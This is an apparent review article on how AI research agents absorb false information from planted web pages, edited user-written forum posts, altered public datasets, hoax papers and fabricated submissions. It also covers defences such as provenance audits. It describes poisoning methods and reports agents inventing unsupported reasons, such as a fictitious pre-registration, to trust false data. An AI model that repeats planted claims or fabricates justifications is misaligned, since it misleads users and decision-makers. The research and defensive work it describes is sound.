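GPT-5.4 adopted false claims less often when they came from a weak source, but it still did so frequently. Of the questions it had previously answered correctly, it switched to the false answer on 84.0% when the claim came from a trade magazine, 82.7% when it came from an official audit, and 54.3% when it came from a hedged post on an anonymous forum.

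### Telling the agent to check

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to check its facts. Zhu and colleagues instructed the agent to treat everything it retrieved as unverified, and to rely on a claim only if a primary source or independent, reliable sources supported it. In tests on DeerFlow, adoption rates ranged from 60% to 76% across models without the instruction, and from 37% to 57% with it.

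Another defence used a second agent to check the finished report claim by claim, search for evidence and correct or remove whatever it couldn't support. On its own, this reduced the rates to between 20% and 58%. Using both defences worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B, and the lowest rate was 15%.

For Intern-S1-Pro, adding the second defence to the first seems to have made no difference. The model's adoption rate was 76% with no defence, 57% with the instruction, 58% with the second agent and 62% with both. There were only 100 questions, so the difference of four or five reports between one defence and both could easily be chance. Zhu and colleagues note that the second agent searched the same mixture of true and false documents as the first, so it could find the false document again and believe it. It might even have replaced a correct sentence with a false one, since its job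 was to correct claims that the evidence contradicted.

Instructions work much better when they describe the problem. In *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to verify the answer raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 out of 100. The score rose to 67 with another instruction, which warned that some documents might be summaries that state an answer directly and said to follow the underlying records if the two conflicted. So GPT-5.4 can do the checking, but a user in an ordinary investigation wouldn't know which kind of document to warn it about. Always preferring records to summaries could also backfire if someone had falsified the records.

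Dong and colleagues found that reminding agents about unreliable websites had little effect, while using a separate model to filter the search results cut successful deceptions by roughly half. Another of their experiments, in which an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini could make up to nine searches, supports the idea that agents stop too soon. The unreliable website deceived the agent in 74.3% of runs when it could stop at any time, but in only 36.7% when it had to use all nine searches. Making an agent keep searching takes time and money, but it doesn't require anyone to know in advance what the falsehood looks like.

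### Relying on a few pages that anyone can edit

A false document can mislead an agent only if the agent finds it. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied how often agents might find such documents on sites like Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, where users write the content. They asked three open-source agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) 176 questions on 11 topics. Pages from these sites made up 16.7% to 23.4% of what the agents retrieved.

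The same pages kept turning up. The researchers measured this with a page's *recurrence*, the share of questions on a topic for which an agent retrieves it. For a page u, an agent A and a set Q of related questions, it is

ρ(u) = (number of questions in Q for which A retrieves u) / (number of questions in Q)

If an agent retrieves the same forum thread for six of ten questions about street lighting, the thread's recurrence is 0.6. On at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved at least one user-written page for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved a single YouTube page for 11 different questions. An agent may therefore make many searches and still depend on a few pages that strangers can change.

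To see what a change could do, the researchers intercepted the search results on their way to the agent and added a short text promoting an invented product or business. They did this only when the real search had returned the chosen page, and they changed nothing on the live web. They then counted how often the final report named the invention. Because no report named it unless the agent had received the altered text, the overall rate is exactly

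Pr(mention) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(mention given exposure)

Co-STORM received the altered page in 60.6% of runs and named the invention in 50.6% of those, or 30.7% of all runs.

| Agent | Received the altered page | Named the invention, if it received the page | Named the invention, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

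The paper's best-known figure, 38–51%, is the share of reports that mentioned the invented item when the search returned the planted text. The introduction and results both support this reading, but the abstract makes the figure easy to misread by describing it as the share of reports that cited the planted text. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports mentioned the item. The abstract's other range, 30–53%, also covers only runs in which the agent received the planted text. It comes from a test in which agents read whole discussion threads, where the overall rate was 18–31%.

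Naming a product is also a weaker outcome than adopting a false conclusion, since a report can name something without recommending it. But some reports did recommend the invented products. One described a restaurant that doesn't exist as highly recommended for authentic Mexican food.

After an early version of the paper appeared, the moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements said that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers this way, and they tightened their rules. The researchers then tested Co-STORM on 460 questions about supplements. Because these questions were more varied, the agent received the altered text in only 21.5% of runs. It named a made-up compound in 46.5% of those runs, or 10% of all reports.

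None of the defences that Zhang and colleagues tried fully solved the problem. One was to block user-written sites, which prevents this kind of manipulation. They write in their abstract that blocking makes reports worse, but a model's average rating of Co-STORM's reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They think such ratings may not reflect the loss of first-hand experience. This is plausible, because a forum may be the only place where customers explain how they managed to cancel a contract. The official would probably lose very little by blocking these sites for a question about road accidents.

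They also looked for unnatural-sounding text, since some older attacks used garbled words. The planted text was slightly more fluent than real users' posts, so a filter for odd writing would have removed the wrong posts. The best of three detectors scored 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Last, the researchers compared each altered report with a clean report on the same question. These pairs were more alike than pairs of clean reports on different questions about the same topic, so the researchers concluded that such comparisons can't detect the manipulation. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a better baseline, because reports on different questions ought to differ. Still, one added restaurant changes very little of a long report, so a measure of overall similarity is unlikely to detect it.

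### Do stronger models resist better?

The evidence conflicts on whether models with higher benchmark scores are more resistant to adopting false conclusions. Zhu and colleagues compared their three models using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several tests. Intern-S1-Pro scored 22, and its rates of adopting false conclusions were 76% with DeerFlow and 55% with WebThinker. Qwen3.5-397B scored 34, with rates of 60% and 50%, and DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored 44, with rates of 65% and 60%. The model with the middle score therefore had the lowest adoption rate in both cases. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that a higher score brings more resistance.

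The choice of agent can matter as much as the choice of model. Intern-S1-Pro adopted false conclusions much less often with WebThinker than with DeerFlow, mainly because WebThinker found a false document for 72% of the questions and DeerFlow for 94%. Once either agent had found one, the false conclusion was adopted at similar rates, 76.4% with WebThinker and 80.9% with DeerFlow.

Dong and colleagues tested 17 models on 300 cases and found much larger differences. With the same type of agent, the unreliable website succeeded in 77.8% of runs with GPT-4.1-mini and 4.6% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that reason at length before answering generally did better. These rates cover five problems, including hidden advertising, prompt injection and misinformation, which was the hardest to resist.

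The low rates may understate how often the stronger models can be fooled, because the researchers kept only cases that fooled a small model, Qwen3-8B. The stronger models did worse on advertising cases that had also fooled GPT-5-mini on its lowest reasoning setting. GPT-5-mini's failure rate on its normal setting was 30.9% on these cases and 6.2% on the easier ones, while the rates for OpenAI's o4-mini were 86.4% and 49.7%. The 4.6% rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is therefore not a safe estimate of how often it would fail against a more capable deceiver.

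The newer models tested in *DRNOISE* did badly. The last column of the table below shows how often each model gave the planted answer to questions it had answered correctly without the false article.

| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it | Switched to the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
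| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best score both with and without the false articles, which suggests that ability helps somewhat. But DeepSeek V4 Flash scored higher than GPT-5.4 without the false articles and much lower with them. Qwen3-32B switched answers least often, but it had so few correct answers to lose that this is weak evidence of resistance.

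The two tests require different skills, which may explain the conflicting results. Dong and colleagues surrounded one dubious website with real pages on the same subject, and they didn't tell the model that generated the website to write persuasively. A careful reader could often see which page to distrust. In *DRNOISE*, the false article was the only document that answered the question directly, and an agent needed several steps to discover that it was wrong. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a true report that stated the answer, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63. Stronger models may be good at choosing the better of two explicit answers but still tend to accept an explicit answer when it is the only one they find.

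Companies have released more capable models since these tests. The newer models may fail at different rates, but the results so far give no good reason to assume that they don't fail.

### How far simulated exposure applies to the web

All four teams planted their falsehoods in simulated search results or private document collections, because publishing them could have misled real people. Their results are therefore more reliable evidence of what agents do with a false document than of how often agents encounter one.

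The share of an agent's reports that reach a false conclusion can be far lower than the rate at which it adopts false conclusions it encounters. Zhu and colleagues found that DeerFlow with DeepSeek-V4 Pro retrieved a false document for 96% of the questions and adopted its conclusion in 67.7% of those cases. If only 1% of investigations on the real web turned up such a document, and the adoption rate stayed the same, about 0.7% of reports (0.01 × 0.677) would reach the false conclusion. Nobody knows the true rate of exposure, and it must vary enormously between well-covered and obscure subjects.

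Zhang and colleagues came closer to real conditions by altering only pages that a live search had returned. But they didn't test whether moderators would delete the planted text or how long a search engine would take to list it. Their agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so newer products might do better. User-written pages made up 0.4% of citations (3 of 748) from OpenAI's own research agent, compared with 12.1% from Gemini Deep Research. Both companies run their searches on their own servers, so the researchers couldn't test how either product would respond to altered pages.

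Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 examine 8,933 top results from ordinary searches, and it flagged 4.3% as probable content farms, sites that publish large amounts of shallow, though not necessarily false, text to attract visitors. In another test, they asked Qwen3-8B 1,000 yes-or-no questions about health, with and without web search. Turning search on changed 46 answers, most often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment. They also describe a developer who lost about $2,500 after code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable page exposed his private key.

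Simulations can also make agents look better than they are. Dong and colleagues used only one unreliable site per case and put it last in the results. When they asked for more persuasive text, it misled agents more often. Zhu and colleagues used only documents that five models could recognise as false. A falsehood that the models couldn't recognise would presumably be at least as hard for an agent to reject.

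AI companies could get better figures without publishing anything false. They control the search tools in their own products, so they could plant false documents in the search results during internal tests, as Dong and colleagues suggest.

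## Fabricated papers and datasets in scientific research

Research agents are more likely to adopt a false conclusion from a document that looks like a scientific paper, and human scientists sometimes cite papers they haven't read. In a hoax that began in 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye disease called bixonimania to see whether language models would treat it as real. Within weeks chatbots were describing it to users, and before the end of the year a medical journal had published a paper that mentioned it as an emerging condition.

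### An invented disease

The team published two blog posts, the first in March 2024, and then two preprints (papers posted online before peer review). In them, the team claimed that blue light from screens discoloured people's eyelids.

Anyone who read the preprints closely should have seen that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser". The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and names the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation among its funders. The preprint's "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red. It also reports results for skin types Q to Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, which only has types I to VI.

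The most obvious jokes are in the body of the paper. Apart from the strange wavelengths and skin types, the abstract reads like the summary of an ordinary trial, with fifty participants, a control group and p-values. A chatbot that received only the abstract from a search engine would not have seen the mentions of the made-up individuals or the foundation.

In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania, an invented disease, "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of the questions named the disease, and others asked about eyelid colour and blue light. *Nature* reported these answers, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* summarises the report.

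In November 2024 the medical journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes, or periorbital melanosis (POM). In one sentence of a long discussion, just after a passage on screen time, the paper calls bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and gives a reference for it. The study found that patients with more severe POM spent more time looking at screens, but it didn't measure blue light or diagnose anyone with bixonimania.

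The journal retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), gives the reason as three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and says the authors disagree with the decision. The second preprint stayed online longer, until the server withdrew it on 10 April 2026, three days after *Nature* published its report. The page that replaced it, *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), says the content was fabricated.

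### What the hoax can show

The hoax shows that a few web pages about an invented disease can lead several major chatbots to describe it as real, and that a false claim can get from a preprint into a peer-reviewed journal. It doesn't show how often either happens. Osmanovic Thunström tested the chatbots informally, and there is no published count of how many questions she asked or how many answers mentioned the disease.

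Her account suggests that the chatbots didn't readily mention bixonimania. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she recalls describing pink eyelids to a chatbot, which first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It named bixonimania only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned long hours at a screen and blue-light glasses. A patient who asked only one question might never have heard of it.

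It is also unclear from the hoax how the claim reached the chatbots. Osmanovic Thunström describes the hoax as a demonstration of how web text becomes training data. But the first blog post was only weeks old when the chatbots gave the April answers, and pre-training alone takes weeks or months. The chatbots more likely found the claim through web search, especially since nobody else had written about bixonimania, which made the term a data void. Later models could have learned the word in training.

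She also says that the Cureus paper made chatbots treat the disease as more credible. This is plausible, but she would have needed a comparison to establish it. For example, she could have invented several diseases, arranged for a citation of only some of them, and asked the same questions about all of them. (Arranging false citations in real journals would be hard to justify, so a simulation would be better.)

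### Altered copies of real datasets

A dataset is harder than a paper to check by reading. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) tests what happens when a research agent finds an altered copy of a real dataset on a public data platform. It calls the threat "indirect data poisoning" because the deceiver never touches the agent, its training data or the user's instructions. The altered files contain no hidden commands.

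The tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 proposal that "Doubt is our product", but a company that wanted studies to raise doubt had to pay for research, ghostwriters and academics willing to sign. Gyevnár and colleagues, who draw this comparison, worry that honest scientists with AI agents might now do the same work for nothing, though they describe this as a scenario that nobody has yet observed.

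The researchers chose five topics:

- discrimination in hiring
- immigration and fertility rates in Europe
- the race of drivers whom Philadelphia police stop
- the safety of self-driving cars in California
- whether using generative AI reduces people's motivation for later tasks

They made two altered versions of the data on each topic, pushing the conclusion in opposite directions, and made only one version available at a time. They tested three agents: Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each agent received a short neutral prompt, a more detailed one, or a long one asking for critical analysis. With five repeats, that gives

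3 agents × 5 topics × 2 versions × 3 prompts × 5 repeats = 450 runs

For the Philadelphia topic, the real dataset runs to mid-2018, and in it the rate at which police stopped Black drivers stayed about the same. The researchers made two altered versions by adding invented stops up to the end of 2024. After 2018, the rate fell steadily in one version and rose steadily in the other. They gave each version a description file that supported its false trend. A different member of the team wrote the prompts without seeing the altered data. The shortest was just a request for research on traffic stop rates and driver race in Philadelphia, and none of the prompts mentioned a dataset.

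An agent that downloaded one of these files could correctly calculate the yearly rates from more than four million rows, draw an accurate graph, and still report a change in policing that never appeared in any police record.

### How often the agents used the false data

The agents retrieved the altered dataset in 84.22% of runs. In 49.56%, the agent's report included false statistics or a false conclusion with no caveat about the dataset, which the researchers call "full success". In another 9.78%, the agent included them but added a caveat or partly recognised that something was wrong. The two opposite versions of the dataset misled the agents about equally often, so the agents weren't simply accepting whichever answer they already favoured.

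The agents flagged a problem in only 27 of 450 runs (6%). In 23 of those, they attributed the problem to poor methods or a reporting error. In the other four, an agent recognised that someone might have tampered with the data.

| Agent | False results in the report without a caveat | Flagged a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 62.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code | 55.3% | 4.7% |
| Codex | 31.3% | 11.3% |

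Codex did best on both measures, but it flagged only 17 of its 150 runs, so catching false results can't be the main reason it had a lower rate of them.

The topic mattered about as much as the agent. The rate of full success ranged from 35.6% for self-driving cars to 68.9% for AI and motivation. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the prompts about self-driving cars made the agents wary by mentioning inconsistent reporting rules, whereas the motivation question is new and research on it is unsettled. An agent has less evidence to check a surprising result against when few people have studied the subject.

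Asking for critical analysis helped. Agents drew a false conclusion in 61.33% of runs with the shortest prompt and 26.67% with the critical one. The researchers attribute much of this to luck in searching, because agents with the critical prompt retrieved the false dataset less often (76.67% of runs, compared with 90.67%). But their figures suggest that this was the smaller part. Among runs that retrieved the dataset, the share with a false conclusion was

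- shortest prompt: 61.33 / 90.67 ≈ 68%
- critical prompt: 26.67 / 76.67 ≈ 35%

If that share had stayed at 68%, the drop in retrieval would have lowered the rate of false conclusions only to about 52%. So most of the improvement came from what the agents did once they had the data. They were no better at recognising it as false, but they more often set it aside for other reasons, for example because it wasn't suitable for showing cause and effect or hadn't been peer-reviewed.

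### Why the genuine dataset didn't always help

In some runs, an agent that had both the genuine dataset and the altered copy didn't investigate the conflict, but questioned the genuine study's methods and accepted the false study. Gyevnár and colleagues observed this by reading the agents' records and don't say how often it happened.

The false description files partly explain why agents preferred the false data. The file on AI and motivation described the dataset as a new version that fixed methodological problems in the original study. An agent that believed this would have an apparently good scientific reason to prefer it. But a dataset's own description is poor evidence of its quality, because an honest researcher and a forger would both claim to have improved on earlier work.

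Comparing the two Philadelphia datasets could even have made the false one look better. Up to mid-2018 they match, because one is a copy of the other, and after that the genuine dataset has nothing to compare. In Bayesian terms,

P(early years match | later years genuine) ≈ P(early years match | later years invented) ≈ 1

so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the match is worthless as evidence about the later years. An agent could easily mistake it for independent confirmation. It would need a different source for the years after 2018, such as the city's own published totals.

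The agents also made up reasons to trust the false data. One said the study had been pre-registered, meaning the researchers had publicly filed their plan before collecting data, but this appeared nowhere in the files. Another said that a peer-reviewed paper citing the genuine dataset also cited the altered one. Agents often explained surprising results by combining real literature with the false description, which would make the error very hard for a human reader to trace.

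### Testing a provenance audit

Gyevnár and colleagues then tried two defences in another 450 runs, using only the shortest prompt. The first was a persona. They added instructions to the agent describing a scientist who is honest, critical and careful with statistics. The second kept the persona and added an audit of each dataset's *provenance*, the record of where it came from and how it was changed. The agent had to

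- look for credible papers that use the dataset
- check signs of use such as downloads and citations
- look for statistical anomalies
- compare the dataset with others on the same subject
- consider whether someone might have manipulated it

It then combined the five results into one assessment.

With the persona alone, 16.67% of runs still ended in full success for the false data. With the audit, none did.

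| Condition | Used the false data | False results in the report, with or without a caveat | Flagged a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 86.0% | 77.3% | 8.0% |
| Persona | 80.7% | 55.3% | 30.7% |
| Persona and audit | 40.0% | 8.7% | 77.3% |

The 40% is consistent with a success rate of zero because "used" means only that the agent analysed the false data at some point. In most of these runs, the agent later identified the data as poisoned or left the results out of its report. In 13 of the 150 audited runs, false results reached the report with a warning or a partial detection, and these could still mislead a reader who skips the caveats.

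Agents with the persona analysed the false data almost as often as agents with no defence, but were less likely to base a conclusion on the results.

The researchers didn't test the audit with any of its checks removed, so it isn't clear which ones are necessary. A bad score for consistency with other datasets was the strongest predictor of a high-risk rating, followed by statistical anomalies, but this mainly shows how the agent weighted the scores, because it based the rating on them. Some of the checks also have known weaknesses. People can inflate download counts, and for 16 months anyone looking for a peer-reviewed paper that mentioned bixonimania would have found one.

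Running several agents also helped. Gyevnár and colleagues counted how often at least one of the three flagged the false data in matching runs. With the persona, this raised detection from 30.7% to 72%. If each agent had a 30.7% chance of noticing and the three were independent, the expected figure would be

1 − (1 − 0.307)³ ≈ 67%

which is close to the result. That is encouraging, since language models from different companies often make the same mistakes on exam questions. Here they mostly noticed the false data in different runs. With the audit, the combined rate was 96%.

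### Would the audit reject good data?

An audit that rejected every dataset would also catch every false one, so the false positive rate matters too. Gyevnár and colleagues report that their audit advised against using a genuine dataset in three cases, for a false positive rate of 2.0%. All three datasets had real statistical anomalies. The researchers attribute the errors to how the agents combined the five checks, since no single check had identified the data as poisoned.

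This is a good sign, but they didn't run a trial in which all the data was sound. The three cases in 150 runs are also 2% of runs, not 2% of the genuine datasets that the agents examined. Nor did they report how many genuine datasets get rejected when an objection from any one of three agents is enough.

Even a 2% false-positive rate could matter a lot if false datasets are rare. Suppose one dataset in 1,000 is false, and the audit flags 77% of false datasets and 2% of genuine ones. Out of 100,000 datasets, it would flag 77 of the 100 false ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 genuine ones, so only about one flag in 27 would be correct. This would be acceptable if a flag led to a closer look, but not if agents silently discarded every flagged dataset. The loss would probably fall hardest on new datasets and those from small research groups, which have few citations and downloads for the audit to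 find.

### How realistic the test was

The researchers kept the false datasets in private repositories so that they wouldn't mislead anyone. They built a search tool that covered GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle and the Open Science Framework, and that made the private files look public. They told the agents to use this tool before searching the wider internet.

This set-up makes the 84.22% retrieval rate hard to apply to the real world. The tool also returned many genuine datasets, and the agents had to choose among the results. In spot checks without the instruction to use the tool, agents still looked for datasets on their own, but those checks didn't measure how often an agent would find one particular new file from an unknown account. On a public platform, other users might report a false dataset or point out its problems, but one that stayed up for years could become easier to find as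 people used it.

The outcomes after retrieval are probably more informative. Of the 379 runs that retrieved the false data, 223 (59%) produced a report that included false results without a caveat.

All five topics were social or technical questions on which experts disagree, and all the datasets were tables. Gyevnár and colleagues think agents may have firmer expectations in medicine or the natural sciences, which would help them notice a false result, but a well-made false dataset in those fields could take more expertise to spot. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the runs. One of the researchers also scored 45 runs from the main experiment by hand, and these scores agreed well with the model's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

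The study also ended with the agent's report, so it didn't test whether a scientist or reviewer would notice the problem before publication.

### Paper mills

Most bad science has nothing to do with AI agents. A *paper mill* is a business that sells fabricated or worthless papers to people who need publications for a degree or promotion. Its customers generally don't care whether anyone believes the findings, so a mill has no particular false conclusion to promote. Its papers can still mislead an agent that treats publication as evidence that somebody did the research.

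Bayes' rule gives an idea of the damage. Suppose that an honest study would report a link between a gene and a cancer 80% of the time if the link were real and 5% of the time if it weren't. One such report has a likelihood ratio of 16, enough to take a reader from even odds to 94% confidence. Now suppose that a fifth of the papers in the field come from mills, which always report a link. The ratio becomes

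(0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 1) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.84 / 0.24 = 3.5

and the reader's confidence should be only 78%. The honest papers have lost most of their value as well, because the reader can't tell them apart from the others.

The real share of mill papers is much harder to establish, and it must vary between fields. *Schneider Shorts of 1 May 2026* (2026), a post on the blog For Better Science, covers a study by Anna Abalkina and colleagues of conferences run by the engineering society IEEE, and describes those conferences as "overrun" by Indian paper mills. That is a serious charge, but it doesn't provide a percentage for the calculation.

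We can't get the percentage from retraction counts either. Cureus reports, as part of its work to safeguard credibility, that it published 108,394 articles between 2009 and the end of April 2026 and retracted 227 of them, or 0.2%. But a low retraction rate could mean that a journal published few bad papers or that it published many and caught few.

Some of the papers that do get caught made implausible claims. In August 2025 the journal *Medicine* retracted a case report about a man whose heart was supposedly in his abdomen, along with five other papers with shared authors. Retraction Watch (2025), a site that tracks retractions, had reported a week before the retractions that investigators believed the case report's images came from a 2015 satirical paper. As with bixonimania, a joke had become medical evidence once someone repeated it in a serious journal. According to the database Web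 of Science, nobody had cited any of the six papers, so they had probably done little harm among scientists. An agent searching for rare heart conditions could still have found the case report, since search engines can return uncited papers.

### Retracted papers in AI answers

Retraction is the main way to withdraw a false paper from the scientific literature, but whether it changes an AI system's answer depends on how the system obtained the paper.

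Retracting the paper has no effect on a model already trained on it until the developer retrains or corrects the model. Anyone who built a training set in 2025 could have included the Cureus paper with nothing to mark it as unreliable. Even in a newer training set, the paper and its retraction notice may be separate documents. The notice is only a few lines long and doesn't contain the word "bixonimania", so a model might learn the claim from the paper without connecting it to the notice.

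When an AI agent searches the web, the way a publisher handles a retraction can affect whether the agent repeats the false claim. The preprint server replaced the text of the second bixonimania preprint with a withdrawal statement, so an agent that follows the link today finds no false claim to repeat. Cureus published its retraction notice as a separate document with its own identifier and left the original paper's text available. Journals have good reason to keep retracted papers readable, since researchers may need to see what went wrong. But an agent that reads the paper from a saved file or a copy on another website could miss the notice.

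The claim can also remain in papers that repeated it. If another paper had cited the Cureus paper for its sentence on bixonimania, the citing paper would carry no warning after the retraction. An agent would have to follow the reference and check whether the Cureus paper had been retracted.

Checking whether a paper has been retracted before relying on it takes little effort and seems clearly worth doing. But it would not have helped anyone who asked about bixonimania between November 2024 and March 2026, because the paper had not yet been retracted.

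### AI reviewers and fabricated papers

Since retraction can take more than a year, it would be better to stop fabricated papers before publication. Conferences have begun experimenting with AI-assisted peer review, and an AI reviewer could in principle read every submission closely. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI reviewers would notice when a paper had no real research behind it.

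Researchers had GPT-5 write papers on AI topics without running any experiments, so the model invented all the results and graphs. Each paper used either one or all of five kinds of misleading presentation, such as implausibly large improvements or a proof with a hidden gap. Three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed the papers, and the researchers averaged each paper's overall scores.

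To decide what score counted as acceptance, the study ran the same reviewers on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It set a stricter threshold of 7 to match the conference's real acceptance rate of about 32% as closely as possible. Above a looser threshold of 6.667, human reviewers would probably have accepted at least half the papers.

The AI reviewers accepted 32% to 67% of the fabricated papers at the stricter threshold and 49% to 82% at the looser one, depending on how the papers were presented. Even the least successful kind of presentation did about as well as the average real submission. Papers that claimed extraordinary improvements had the highest acceptance rates.

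At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern about 31% to 52% of the papers, depending on the kind of paper. Almost all of these concerns came from o3, which still gave the papers it questioned an acceptance-level score 26% to 52% of the time. The figures for o4-mini are higher, reaching 100% for three kinds of paper, but it raised so few concerns that they cover only a handful of papers.

Adding more reviewers wouldn't necessarily help. Jiang and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, averaging *M* independent reviewers limits the chance of a wrong decision to

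P(wrong decision) ≤ exp(−Mγ² / (2σ² + ⅔(b − a)γ))

Here γ is the distance between the paper's expected score and the threshold, σ² is the variance of a single reviewer's score, and *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest possible scores. On a scale from 1 to 10, with γ = 1 and σ² = 1, the limit is 69% for three reviewers and about 2% for thirty.

But a decision counts as "wrong" here only if it differs from the one the reviewers' expected score would give. If these models give a fabricated paper an expected score of 8 and the threshold is 7, thirty reviewers would accept it at least 97% of the time. Averaging reduces random variation between reviews but does not correct a mistake that all the reviewers tend to make.

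The researchers also asked the models directly whether papers were fabricated, using 50 generated papers and 50 real ICLR submissions. Accuracy ranged from 45% to 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. When o3 had only this task, it flagged 98% of the fabricated papers but also 84% of the real ones. When the models also wrote a full review, o3 did better, flagging 82% of the fabricated papers and 45% of the real ones, while GPT-4.1 flagged no papers.

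Asking for a fabrication check as part of the review also raised the acceptance rate across the 100 papers from 28% to 44% at the stricter threshold. Jiang and colleagues treat this as a failure, but they don't report separate rates for real and fabricated papers. Half of the papers were real, so some of the extra acceptances may have been correct.

All three reviewers are older models, and newer ones may be better at this. In the test, they could read the paper but couldn't search the literature, run code or inspect the original data. A carefully invented table of results can look exactly like a real one, so a better reader wouldn't always catch it. The dataset audit had an advantage because it made agents look for evidence outside the file. Even an AI reviewer with those tools would have trouble checking a paper whose experiments were too expensive to repeat and whose authors hadn't shared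 their data.

Jiang and colleagues recommend that conferences not accept any paper with an integrity flag unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. This would stop AI reviewers from raising a concern and then ignoring it. With o3 as the detector, though, the rule would have sent between 45% and 84% of the genuine papers to a senior reviewer.

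## How false output spreads into decisions and new sources

Suppose the city official's agent wrongly reports that LED street lighting cuts night-time accidents by 30%. She may sign a lighting contract because of this claim. The city may then publish the report, where other people's agents can find it. Most of the experiments described so far stopped when the system gave its answer, so researchers know much less about these later steps.

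### Do people check before they act?

Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with help from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the model's recommendations on three of the cases. All the doctors could ignore the recommendations and use their ordinary references. The doctors given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others.

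These averages cover all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the 11.6-point gap means a drop of about 23 points on the other three. The doctors had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically, which should have made them more careful than most users. But this was a small trial on paper cases, and no patient was harmed. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better on their own.

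In 2025 Australia's employment department published a review by the consulting firm Deloitte of a computer system that penalises people on benefits. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited papers that don't exist and quoted words that a judge never wrote. In October the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would repay part of its fee of about A$440,000. A corrected version disclosed that the firm had used an OpenAI model. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed, and there is no public evidence that the errors affected anyone's benefits.

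Most people probably check less than Rudge did, since many users of news chatbots don't regularly click through to the original articles. Checking can also be a lot of work. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 sources per answer, more than most users are likely to open. Across the four chatbots, 8.8% of answers had no citations, and the share was highest for health questions, at nearly 12%.

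People sometimes act on an AI system's judgement about a person. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review, days after awarding the prize. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of the story as AI-generated. The story's author denies using AI, and nobody has settled the matter.

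Detectors disagree with one another. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 1,000 articles. Of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, GPTZero classified 108 as human-written. This doesn't show which detector was right, but it is a good reason not to take away a prize based on one detector's result.

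Documented harm from false information in AI answers is harder to find than laboratory evidence. One example is the developer mentioned earlier, who lost money after using unsafe code from ChatGPT. In experiments, false training data has changed a small model's choices, as in the guessing game with capital cities. The audits of Russian propaganda counted answers and links but did not follow users afterwards. Users may well have voted, donated or invested differently because of those answers, but the audits are not evidence that they did.

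### A thousand offices with one adviser

Now suppose that 1,000 city offices have to answer the same yes-or-no question about street lighting. If each office has a 5% chance of getting it wrong, independently of the others, about 50 will be wrong. The standard deviation is

√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 7

so the number will almost always be between 30 and 70.

If all the offices instead follow one AI system that is wrong on 5% of questions, then on most questions nobody is wrong, and on the rest everybody is. The average number of wrong offices per question is

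0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 50

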